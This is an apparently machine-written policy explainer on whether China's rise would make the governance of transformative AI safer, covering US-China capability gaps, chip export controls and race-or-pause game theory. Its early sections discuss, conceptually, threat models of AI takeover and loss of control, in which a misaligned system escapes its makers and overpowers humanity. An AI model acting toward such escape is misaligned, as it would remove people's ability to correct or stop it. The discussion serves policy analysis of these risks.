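# Would the rise of China make the governance of transformative AI better or worse?

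## The question and the terms it uses

Companies in the United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Western debate about the two countries is mostly about how the United States can stay ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from one of the main American developers, says the US and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as the Chinese Communist Party's (CCP), because AI may soon let governments repress their citizens on a new scale and may shift the balance of power between nations. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy is also partly motivated by a related belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of the intellectual work people do, will gain irreversible dominance.

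A minority view starts from a different danger, and holds that the worst thing AI could do is escape human control. That would hurt Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country built the system, so the nationality of the laboratory would matter much less than how carefully the world decides what to build, test and halt. By that standard, the present arrangement looks poor. A few American companies lead the competition, and according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), their government has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether the systems would be aligned, meaning that they would pursue the ends their makers intend. (The paper bases this partly on a news report from February 2025, so it is a judgement about the administration's early course.) A more powerful China would add a second government that is quicker to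 command its companies, has its own reasons to fear AI it cannot control, and is too strong for Washington to ignore. The world might then govern AI more sensibly, even if Chinese power made many other things worse.

Parts of this argument appear in online discussions among people who worry about AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called DMMF asked what supported the common claim that China would build AGI if Western organisations stopped. One commenter wrote that China "might actually be a better steward of our global safety" than the United States, citing its leaders' apparent concern about climate change and other global catastrophes. Others who fear uncontrolled AI draw the opposite conclusion about China. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* quotes a report according to which the Communist Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises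 and its censorship of news about accidents all make an AI catastrophe more likely.

### Which danger, and which kind of AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is based only on effects, so a system could qualify without being able to do everything a person can. Other terms are defined by ability. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* uses "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability. Since 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" (SI) as its name for advanced AI in general, which does not imply that superhuman AI exists.

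Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can correct them any longer. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice against its instructions does not meet this definition, because the company can still retrain it or switch it off. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of very rapid AI progress. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* separates AI takeover, in which a misaligned system overpowers humanity, from human takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence. In a human takeover, the AI does what the people controlling it want, so the danger comes from those people.

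Human takeover is easiest to picture when one country has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough for it to impose its will on every rival. The prospect of such an advantage can make loss of control more likely. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute argued that because a lead in AI may turn into overwhelming military advantage, states have a reason to pursue even very dangerous research to get ahead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, suggests that Beijing might see an American superintelligence that escaped American control as no better for China than American domination, since it could disempower both countries.

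A person's view of racing depends largely on which of these dangers they fear most. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *China won't win the AI race* described three positions. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage tend to conclude that their side should race if there is no coordination, an inference the contributor thought sloppy. People who expect a gradual economic and military advantage see even more reason to race. People who think advanced AI will be very hard to control believe the contestants are competing to build something that will kill everyone, themselves included. The case for a stronger China depends on the premise that advanced AI will be very hard to control. Someone who fears a dictator with obedient AI more than disobedient AI could accept the whole argument about Chinese caution and still want China to stay behind.

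A race is a contest in which each side develops AI faster than it would if the other did not exist. Two countries that hurry for purely domestic reasons are not racing. A lead is the time, in months, that the follower needs to match what the leader can do today. It differs from an advantage in compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI. Avi Parrack argues, in a paper that Forethought's *Our research* summarises, that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute rather than a lead of a few months. Even when the lead is short, the two sides may differ greatly in what they can do next.

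### Sanity interventions and the doubt behind them

A sanity intervention is a change meant to make the world's decisions about a danger more careful and better coordinated, rather than to solve the technical problem. Luke Muehlhauser's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (MIRI, 2014) gives an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling observed that ice hockey players almost never wore helmets when the choice was theirs, although almost all of them would have voted for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. Playing without a helmet gives a player a slight edge, perhaps because it is easier to see and hear, but once everyone does it, nobody has an edge and everyone is more likely to be injured. A better helmet would be a technical improvement, whereas a rule requiring helmets is a sanity intervention because it changes only how the players decide.

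Among writers on AI risk, the idea began as a general complaint about human reasoning. On 12 March 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Raising the Sanity Waterline* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that each particular failure of collective reasoning reflects a larger, more general one. His example was religion, which he compared to a dead canary in a coal mine, because removing the bird does not remove the gas. He proposed teaching general habits of thought that would improve reasoning everywhere. Sympathetic readers later applied this to AI, hoping that people who reasoned better would also understand the danger of advanced AI and do something useful about it.

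Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when he wrote his essay, turned the complaint into a claim about institutions. He recalled a meeting of influential people from science, finance and politics at which someone proposed that countries copy one another's best practices. For instance, countries that presume consent to organ donation unless a person opts out get many more donors, so others could do the same. Everyone agreed that this was obviously right and would never happen. At a similar meeting, he asked some economists how to get governments to adopt the most basic lessons of economics, and they laughed and admitted that they had no idea. He reasoned that a civilisation that cannot manage such things should not be handling AI that can improve itself, and compared it to a two-year-old driving a backhoe.

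He split the question into the difficulty of the problem and the competence of those who must solve it. He thought the problem looked hard, partly because controlling something cleverer than its controllers is new and has no record of success. People usually get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures, and AI might allow only a few. He also thought the problem had the same structure as the hockey game, because each developer gains by taking a risk that all of them would prefer to forbid. He offered no proof for his pessimism about competence, which he said came from a mixture of many models and specific facts. He said a proper argument would need a book, and he listed cases for others to study, including why the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer won wider support than the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

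The evidence in the essay is thin, as Muehlhauser more or less says. Two anecdotes about meetings show that some good policies spread slowly. They do not show how governments behave when they believe their own survival is at stake, and Muehlhauser himself raised the example of nuclear weapons, which is awkward for his argument because they have so far not led to an all-out war. Later opinion has nonetheless moved in his direction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failure at 14 to 17% if things went on as usual. The study's explanation resembles the hockey game. A developer that takes precautions loses ground to its competitors, which tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules, so company precautions and regulation may both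 weaken when each ought to make up for the other. These figures are expert opinion and cannot be checked against a record of past AI catastrophes, but they do show that the worry about institutions is no longer confined to a small group around MIRI.

Neither Yudkowsky's post nor Muehlhauser's essay proposes a stronger China as the solution. Muehlhauser named China, Google and the American National Security Agency among the possible builders of a self-improving AI, and his doubts applied to all of them. But some countries do have opt-out organ donation, the example he used, so governments differ in competence. A shift of power towards a government that handled AI more competently would therefore improve the world's handling of AI, even if nobody became wiser. Whether China's government would be more competent is an empirical question. In April 2023, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety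 Community* reported that Yudkowsky had expressed hope for Chinese support for a pause in AI development. It dismissed the official Chinese guideline behind such hopes as a public-relations statement that no one in China was discussing.

Most sanity interventions are much smaller than a change in the balance of world power. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, for example, proposes software for better collective judgement, including notes that would add context to misleading claims wherever they appear online. If such a tool fails, little is lost. Whatever its effect on the sanity of decisions about AI, China's rise would also alter trade, armies and many people's lives.

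### Three stages of China's rise

*China Derangement Syndrome* points out that American warnings that "China wins" shift between at least three meanings: China overthrows and controls the US government; China gains so much wealth and prestige that other countries copy its institutions; or China merely becomes strong enough that nobody can overthrow its regime. "China's rise" is just as vague unless it refers to a specific stage. The three stages in AI are a closer second, in which the United States still leads but by fewer months; parity, in which neither country has a meaningful lead; and leadership, in which China leads and the United States follows.

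One argument that a stronger China would make AI safer is that Beijing can order a company to stop. If China leads, the most advanced system is in a Chinese data centre and the order reaches it. If China is only a closer second, the most advanced system is in America. Beijing can then halt the runner-up but not the system most likely to escape control, and the American developer, with a closer rival, may have a stronger reason to hurry. The argument can therefore fail for a closer second even if everything it assumes about Beijing is true. Open-weight models complicate this, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, and nobody can recall them after release. A Chinese company behind the frontier could still release a dangerous one, so Beijing's power to forbid a release would matter whether or not China leads.

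Evidence about China's conduct may not carry over from one stage to the next either. In the discussion that DMMF opened, a commenter who had spent almost a decade in China called its professed restraint sour grapes. The commenter argued that a country with nothing significant to deploy gives up nothing by promising caution, and predicted that a China closer to AGI would boast of leading the world into a prosperous future. This is one person's impression, and the prediction is untested. Even without it, a country's caution while it is behind is weak evidence of how cautious it would be in the lead.

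Much of the existing work comparing the two countries considers only which one leads. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* asks what a world led by the party would mean for human flourishing, misalignment and war. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an April 2025 post, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI will serve the interests of the great power that builds it, and asks why an American AGI would be better. Because that assumption sets aside loss of control, answering the post's question would not help much in judging whether a smaller lead makes an uncontrolled AI more or less likely.

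### Judging an event and promoting it

Whether China's rise would reduce AI risk is a separate question from whether anyone should try to bring that rise about. A person can consistently believe that it would reduce the risk and that nobody should try to make it happen.

In June 2013 Yudkowsky, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, asked whether slower growth would be good for AI safety. He reasoned that work on safe AI depends on long chains of insight, where each step must wait for the one before it, while work on unsafe AI divides more easily among many people and benefits more from computing power. Growth adds people and computers to both, so it helps the unsafe kind more. Slower growth would leave more time to complete the chain of insight. He wanted to know whether a good person should take or pass up chances to speed growth that came along anyway. He was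 not proposing that anyone deliberately slow the world economy, because such attempts would have very little effect and many would be risky.

Yudkowsky's readers raised difficulties that also apply to China. One observed that the effect of a slowdown depends on its cause. A cold war between China and the United States, for example, would reduce growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. Similarly, China could reach parity because Chinese developers sped up or because American ones slowed down, and these would leave different amounts of time to make AI safe. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky's conclusion depended on a long list of claims, each no more than 50% likely, and put the probability that all of them were true at less than 1%. The reply was that anyone can make any event, even a moon landing, look impossible by listing supposed requirements and leaving out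 other ways it could happen. An argument about China's rise also has many steps, so both the objection and the reply apply to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the questions in the same way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, first covers whether it would be good if brain emulation arrived, meaning software that copies the workings of a particular human brain. It then lists the conditions under which promoting emulation makes more sense, such as pessimism about whether people will learn to control AI by other means. One reason for hesitation is that trying to produce emulations might instead produce AI loosely modelled on the brain, which could be more dangerous. That risk counts against promoting emulation even if emulation itself would be good.

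China's rise could affect AI risk in several ways. It could change how fast China and the United States develop AI. It could change safety investment, which is the money, staff and compute that developers commit, and the delay they accept, to make AI systems safe before and after release. It could also change who can stop a dangerous project, how soon they hear of an accident, and how many capable open-weight models circulate. An agreement between the two governments could become easier or harder to reach, and so could verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep the agreement. China's rise could also change the odds of war and sabotage and, if people keep control of AI, who rules afterwards and for how long.

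## How close China is to the United States in AI

How much China's rise could change depends on how close it already is to the United States in AI, and press estimates of that gap varied widely in the second half of 2026. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the American lead. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that Chinese models could end up nine months behind. Some of the disagreement reflects changes between July and November, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

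### Months behind

The more careful testers usually measure the gap in months. Roughly speaking, they take a Chinese model, find when an American model first did equally well, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and it posts newer results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs its own tests, some on tasks it has not published. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

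| Date | Tester | What the tester compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
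| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these comparisons are between open-weight and closed models, rather than between China and America. They are still a fair guide to the gap between the two countries because, as *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert 2026) points out, the open models that attract attention now come from China. Until about 2025, they nearly always came from Meta.

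The choice of test can change the estimated gap between China and the United States by half a year. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On unpublished programming tasks, the scores were 44% and 78%.

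To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the values that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. UK AISI and Epoch AI also find China behind, though by somewhat less. Their findings are a useful check on CAISI, whose neutrality might be questioned because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the American chip controls.

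Kimi K3 can be used to argue either that China has caught up with the United States or that it is still behind. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and it ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment does not estimate the gap in months.

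An easy test does not show the gap between American and Chinese models. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Kimi K3's site cost $11.91 and Fable 5's cost $48.99, but OpenAI's budget model built one for $4.35, so low cost is not unique to Chinese models. China has caught up for businesses that want a website, but this test shows almost nothing about what the most powerful systems can do.

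Percentages mislead for a related reason. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, which put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from 10 to 15% over the previous year. But when models approach full marks on a test, the difference between their scores has to shrink, even if the leader's margin on harder work stays the same. A harder index gives a very different percentage. In late November, Tom's Hardware listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, which is 28% lower. (Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the preceding weeks, and this cost the Chinese models some ground.)

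Months are a better measure of the gap, but nobody can measure how long the follower will need to match today's best model until it has done so. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, Fable 5 was nine points above both. *How far behind are open models?* raises the same difficulty with an older pair. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, and it is unclear whether that number describes the gap in September 2024, when o1-preview appeared, or the following January, when R1 matched it.

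UK AISI says that its figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden, large gains in hacking that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. All these comparisons cover only models that testers can access, and an American company may have a better one that it has not released.

### Copying and following

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model gains some of the old one's ability without its developer repeating all the work. Many observers believe that Chinese developers have made much of their progress this way, though Tom's Hardware notes that several of those developers deny it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider just behind the leader meets less wind. Besides using distillation, Chinese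 developers can draft by adopting methods that American ones have already shown to work, training on the same practice tasks, reading what American researchers publish, and benefiting from stolen secrets or smuggled chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way. Nobody has observed the second scenario, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But if it is even roughly right, the measured gap understates how far apart the two countries would be if each had to work alone.

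Copying another model's answers, known as distillation, may also raise some scores more than others. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than expected from its other results. This is plausible because a model trained on another's answers learns best what those answers contain, and American companies try to stop their models from giving dangerous ones. But no one has shown that distillation is the cause, and Kimi K3's developers may have worked harder on websites than on hacking.

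American companies are now trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide the step-by-step reasoning their models produce before answering, which is valuable training material. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with this. Its figure of nine months is a forecast of what will happen if such defences work, not a measurement.

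### Chips, money, electricity and people

The United States leads China by far more in resources than in results. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, whereas Avi Parrack estimated about nine times. Any such estimate depends on how one counts the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A sixteenfold advantage in compute gives the United States a lead of only half a year, partly because, as ChinaTalk explains, each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every step required one doubling, the United States could take only four more steps than China. Chinese companies also narrow the gap by learning from the leaders and through clever engineering. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150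 of GPT-5 from the previous August, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute to train GPT-5. (It labels the estimate for GPT-5 speculative.) Compute also determines how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run.

China's weakest point in AI is making chips. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. DeepSeek is moving to them, which means rewriting software it built for Nvidia's.

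The United States also leads in AI revenue and private investment. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because they give their best models away. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. In 2024, for example, it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

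China does better on electricity and talent. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which should make it easier to power large data centres once it has the chips to fill them. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours says that more and more of them stay there to work. A shortage of talent is therefore unlikely to keep China in second place.

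### American chip controls

The American controls work through export licences. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the first major revision, made a year later. BIS began judging chips by their performance density (computing power relative to chip size) instead of how fast they exchange data with one another. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop middlemen from reselling chips to China.

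Chinese companies could still rent computing time on American chips they could not buy. BIS controlled goods, and its earlier advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully import American chips and sell time on them to a Chinese customer. This trade was substantial. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He added that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

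In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted importing countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December it loosened controls further, saying it would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, to approved Chinese customers. Few orders followed. The Chinese government had been pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, so by then both governments were limiting the trade.

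In November 2026 the US government returned to tightening restrictions. BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from getting round the controls "through remote computing arrangements". According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this threshold to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 more advanced ones. The two figures can both be right because each newer chip counts for more of the total.

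The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it applies even when someone else trains a model and then supplies it to a Chinese company. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, and the rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers Washington has not approved.

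It is less clear how restrictive this will be in practice. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could approve many of them. Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers, and the older controls did not always work. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The legal basis is also uncertain, since WilmerHale observes that BIS had previously asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to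 act without one.

The first reported effect of the rule is that Zhipu has delayed new models because it lacks chips. Tom's Hardware attributes this to Reuters and calls it an allegation, and a few weeks is too short to judge the rule. China's foreign ministry has accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to respond.

### Whether China is racing

The Chinese government's main AI policy seems aimed at widespread adoption, whereas most American discussion of these numbers assumes that China is trying to reach AGI first. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The plan's targets are for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with models well behind the frontier.

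Beijing's attitude to the H200 chip also suggests that China is not racing to build superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and thought that whoever built it would rule everyone else, would presumably buy every good chip on offer. China has instead accepted slower progress now so that it can depend less on American suppliers later, which is sensible if the contest will last for decades.

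Some Chinese developers say they are aiming for AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was his company's goal, and that its problem was access to advanced chips rather than money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. Such statements help attract researchers and investors, so they don't prove that the companies plan to act on them. But these companies build models that come within months of the best, which is hard to explain if they only want to supply factories with adequate software.

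Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of a US-China race to superintelligence is largely an American narrative. He found little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to build superintelligence quickly. The narrative helps American companies that want less regulation, and he feared that it could become true if Beijing believed it and joined the race.

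Qian makes a more recent version of the argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States feel safe enough to slow down, and no one had a clear answer. Qian argues that Americans keep concluding that China is catching up because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities, and treat single examples as representative. The reaction to Kimi K3 fits this description fairly well. But China could be racing the United States even if it is losing, so the argument doesn't establish what China is trying to do.

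The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. A government that has built data centres, trained researchers and secured its own supply of chips to spread AI through industry could redirect all of them towards AGI, and outsiders might not notice at first. A secret AGI programme would also leave little public evidence, so its absence from published policy is weaker reassurance than it seems. These points are a reason for caution about the future, but they apply to almost any industrial policy and are not evidence of a race today.

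The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the state mostly pursues adoption and independence from foreign suppliers. The companies' speed doesn't prove that they are hurrying because of America. They would move quickly anyway to beat one another, and following a leader's work makes them faster even if they feel no rivalry. A government that is not racing may still be no more willing to slow down than one that is. El Financiero reports that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed ready to slow down in October 2026, even after Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed some form of slowdown.

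### The stage China has reached

In December 2026 China is second to the United States in AI, and it is closer than before only in a loose sense. Its best models are probably six to nine months behind on the hardest work and less far behind on routine work. The general lag fell to about four months in early 2026, but the autumn figures look more like the seven-month average since 2023 than the start of a steady narrowing. Besides the lag of six to seven months on hacking, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly, and 80,000 Hours puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

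Parity would mean that Chinese models repeatedly matched new American ones within a few weeks of their release, on tests the Chinese developers had not seen. This could happen if Huawei and its suppliers made good chips in large numbers, if American chips became easy to buy or rent again, or if a Chinese laboratory found a training method that needed far less compute. It could also happen if American developers slowed down, though Chinese developers would then have less to copy.

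Taking the lead would be harder for China than reaching parity. A follower can stay close by building on what the leader has already shown to work. To lead, China would have to find the next advances and do all the testing itself, which would require much more compute than it has now.

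## How a stronger rival changes the choice to race or pause

If China came closer to matching the United States in AI, each government's reasons to race or pause would change. Researchers usually study how these reasons balance using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A simple made-up game illustrates most of the argument, and the published models differ mainly in which of its assumptions they change.

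### A race-or-pause game

Suppose the United States and China must each decide, once, whether to race towards transformative AI or pause. Winning is worth +100 to a country and losing is worth −100. If both pause, each gets 0. A catastrophe such as loss of control is worth −1,000 to each country, whichever caused it. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if one country races and 10% if both do. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe.

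Racing alone therefore gives a 95% chance of +100 and a 5% chance of −1,000, an average of +45. The country that paused gets −145 on average. If both race, the result depends on p, the chance of catastrophe, and w, the chance that China wins if there is no catastrophe. On average, the United States gets (1 − p)(1 − 2w) × 100 − 1,000p, and China gets (1 − p)(2w − 1) × 100 − 1,000p.

When w = 0.1, the United States is far ahead. It does better by racing than by pausing whether China pauses (+45 against 0) or races (−28 against −145), so it races. China then gets −172 if it races and −145 if it pauses, so it pauses, because its small chance of winning doesn't outweigh the extra risk. With only the United States racing, the risk is 5%. The United States would refuse a mutual pause because it would get 0 instead of 45.

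At w = 0.5 the countries are level. If America races, China now gets −100 by racing and −145 by pausing, so it races too. Both end up with −100, and the risk is 10%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would be 100 better off if both paused, but would do better still by breaking the pause.

The change between these two cases is sudden. As soon as w passes 0.25, China starts racing and the American average drops from +45 to −55. A rival that is catching up can therefore double the risk well before it reaches parity. Above w = 0.75, the positions reverse. The United States gives up, China races alone, and the risk returns to 5%. China, now the comfortable leader, would be the one to refuse a pause.

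Parity thus raises the risk if there is no agreement, but it also makes an agreement worth having. With America far ahead, the risk is 5%. At parity, it is 10% without a pause and zero with one, so parity lowers the overall risk only if the chance of a pause that both sides keep is above 50%.

All this assumes fairly low risks. The next table keeps the countries level and raises the chance of catastrophe.

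| Risk if one races / if both race | Race alone | Pause while the other races | Both race | Result at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | +45 | −145 | −100 | Both race |
| 10% / 15% | −10 | −190 | −150 | Each races only if the other does |
| 20% / 30% | −120 | −280 | −300 | Both pause |

In the middle row, each country prefers to do what the other does. Both racing and both pausing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither country could do better by changing its choice alone, and which one happens depends on what each expects of the other. With risks this high, an American lead would be safer. At w = 0.1, China would not race even if America did (−218 against −190), so America could pause without fear that China would race. It would choose to pause, since racing alone is worth −10. Parity makes a race possible and brings no benefit to offset that. A false belief would be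 enough to start a race, because America would race if it wrongly thought that China was level and racing.

In the last row, each country pauses whatever the other does, so no treaty is needed. The case for a stronger China therefore depends on the first row, where a dominant America would accept the risk of racing alone. That case is strongest if the danger is large enough to worry about but not enough on its own to make the leader pause.

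### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Developers can also take a course between racing and pausing by choosing how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams of AI developers that each make this choice once. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the risk for everyone. A team far ahead can be careful and still win. Teams are most tempted to skip a test when they are nearly level, because skipping it may decide the race. The model was about development teams, but people have since applied it to countries.

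In that model, a catastrophe could not be worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit and models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. It measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, in multiples of the value of a safe win. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes no such risk, but it is less likely to win if the other races. The model's other parameters are the size of the lead, the share of the prize the winner keeps, and how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

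One of the paper's illustrations assumes that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under the formulas, states at exact parity then race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, racing and pausing are both stable, as in the middle row of the table above. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If one state instead has an 88% chance of winning an even contest, the same formulas imply that both race when C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6, the only stable outcome is for both to pause. Parity therefore makes a mutual pause possible when governments fear catastrophe only moderately, but they must fear it much more before the pause is secure.

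Roussel and colleagues conclude that a race is hardest to avoid near parity. Their formulas suggest that the worst point in this illustration is slightly off parity, when the follower is a close second rather than an equal. When the leader has about a 79% chance of winning, a mutual pause is stable only if C exceeds 3.1, about twice the figure at exact parity. The follower is then close enough to be tempted to race and far enough behind to need a shortcut.

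The paper also argues that a moratorium may be nearer than people think, because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Its evidence for this is weaker, consisting mostly of open letters, American opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024, with almost nothing about how the Chinese government sees the risk. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. None of this affects the algebra, but the algebra doesn't show how large American or Chinese leaders think C is.

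### Rivals at home

Laboratories within a country also compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories in one country and leaves out foreign rivals. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster brings its rewards sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also leaves less time for safety research, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin every laboratory.

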